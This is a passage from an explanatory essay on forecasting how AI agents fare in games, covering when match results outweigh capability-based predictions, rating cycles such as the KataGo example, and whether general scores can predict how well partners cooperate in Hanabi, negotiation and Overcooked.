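Both columns fit all the data up to 1300 equally well but predict different winners at 1600. Ho and colleagues describe a related bias in their fits. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most results lie on the flat part of the curve, which probably makes those benchmarks look harder than they are.

If an evaluator can run a few matches, the results soon become more informative than the map. Twelve games against an evenly matched opponent of known rating give an agent's rating with a standard error of about 100 points. If a map's predictions are typically wrong by 100 points, those twelve games are as informative as the map. It makes sense to start from the map's prediction and give match results more weight as they accumulate.

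### Cycles

Predictions based on a general score cannot account for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is true even if each agent has a separate rating for each role. If A and B play hide-and-seek twice and swap roles, A is the favourite over the two games whenever its seeker and hider ratings add up to more than B's, so these totals rank all the agents in a single order. In Go, KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the opponent trained to exploit KataGo, and that opponent beats KataGo. Any prediction based on one general score per player must get at least one of these three results wrong.

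Such cases may be rare among language models that have not trained against each other. In the tournament by Shadarevian and colleagues, the model with the higher overall strength came out ahead in 41 of the 47 pairs that met, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. However, these results combine many games, so they could hide a cycle within one game.

### Is there a map for partners?

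All these maps predict who will beat whom, but it isn't clear that general scores could ever be enough to predict how well partners will do together. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents by the same method, and the agents did far better with copies of themselves than with each other. They played about equally well, so any reasonable general score would be nearly the same for all of them. A formula that uses only the two partners' general scores would therefore predict nearly the same result whether an agent was paired with a copy of itself or with one of the others.

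An evaluator could still try to use a general capability score to predict an agent's average score with a stated set of partners, but there is little evidence yet on how well this would work. Shadarevian and colleagues did not test purely cooperative games. Their closest game was a contract negotiation in which the two sides could increase the total value of the deal. A model's strength in the betting games had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how much it earned for itself in the negotiation and 0.54 with how much value the two sides created together.

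Instructions can also matter as much as capability. In the Overcooked experiments by Chirra and colleagues, the same language model, with the same general score, could write a partner that played well or poorly with strangers, depending on what the researchers asked for.
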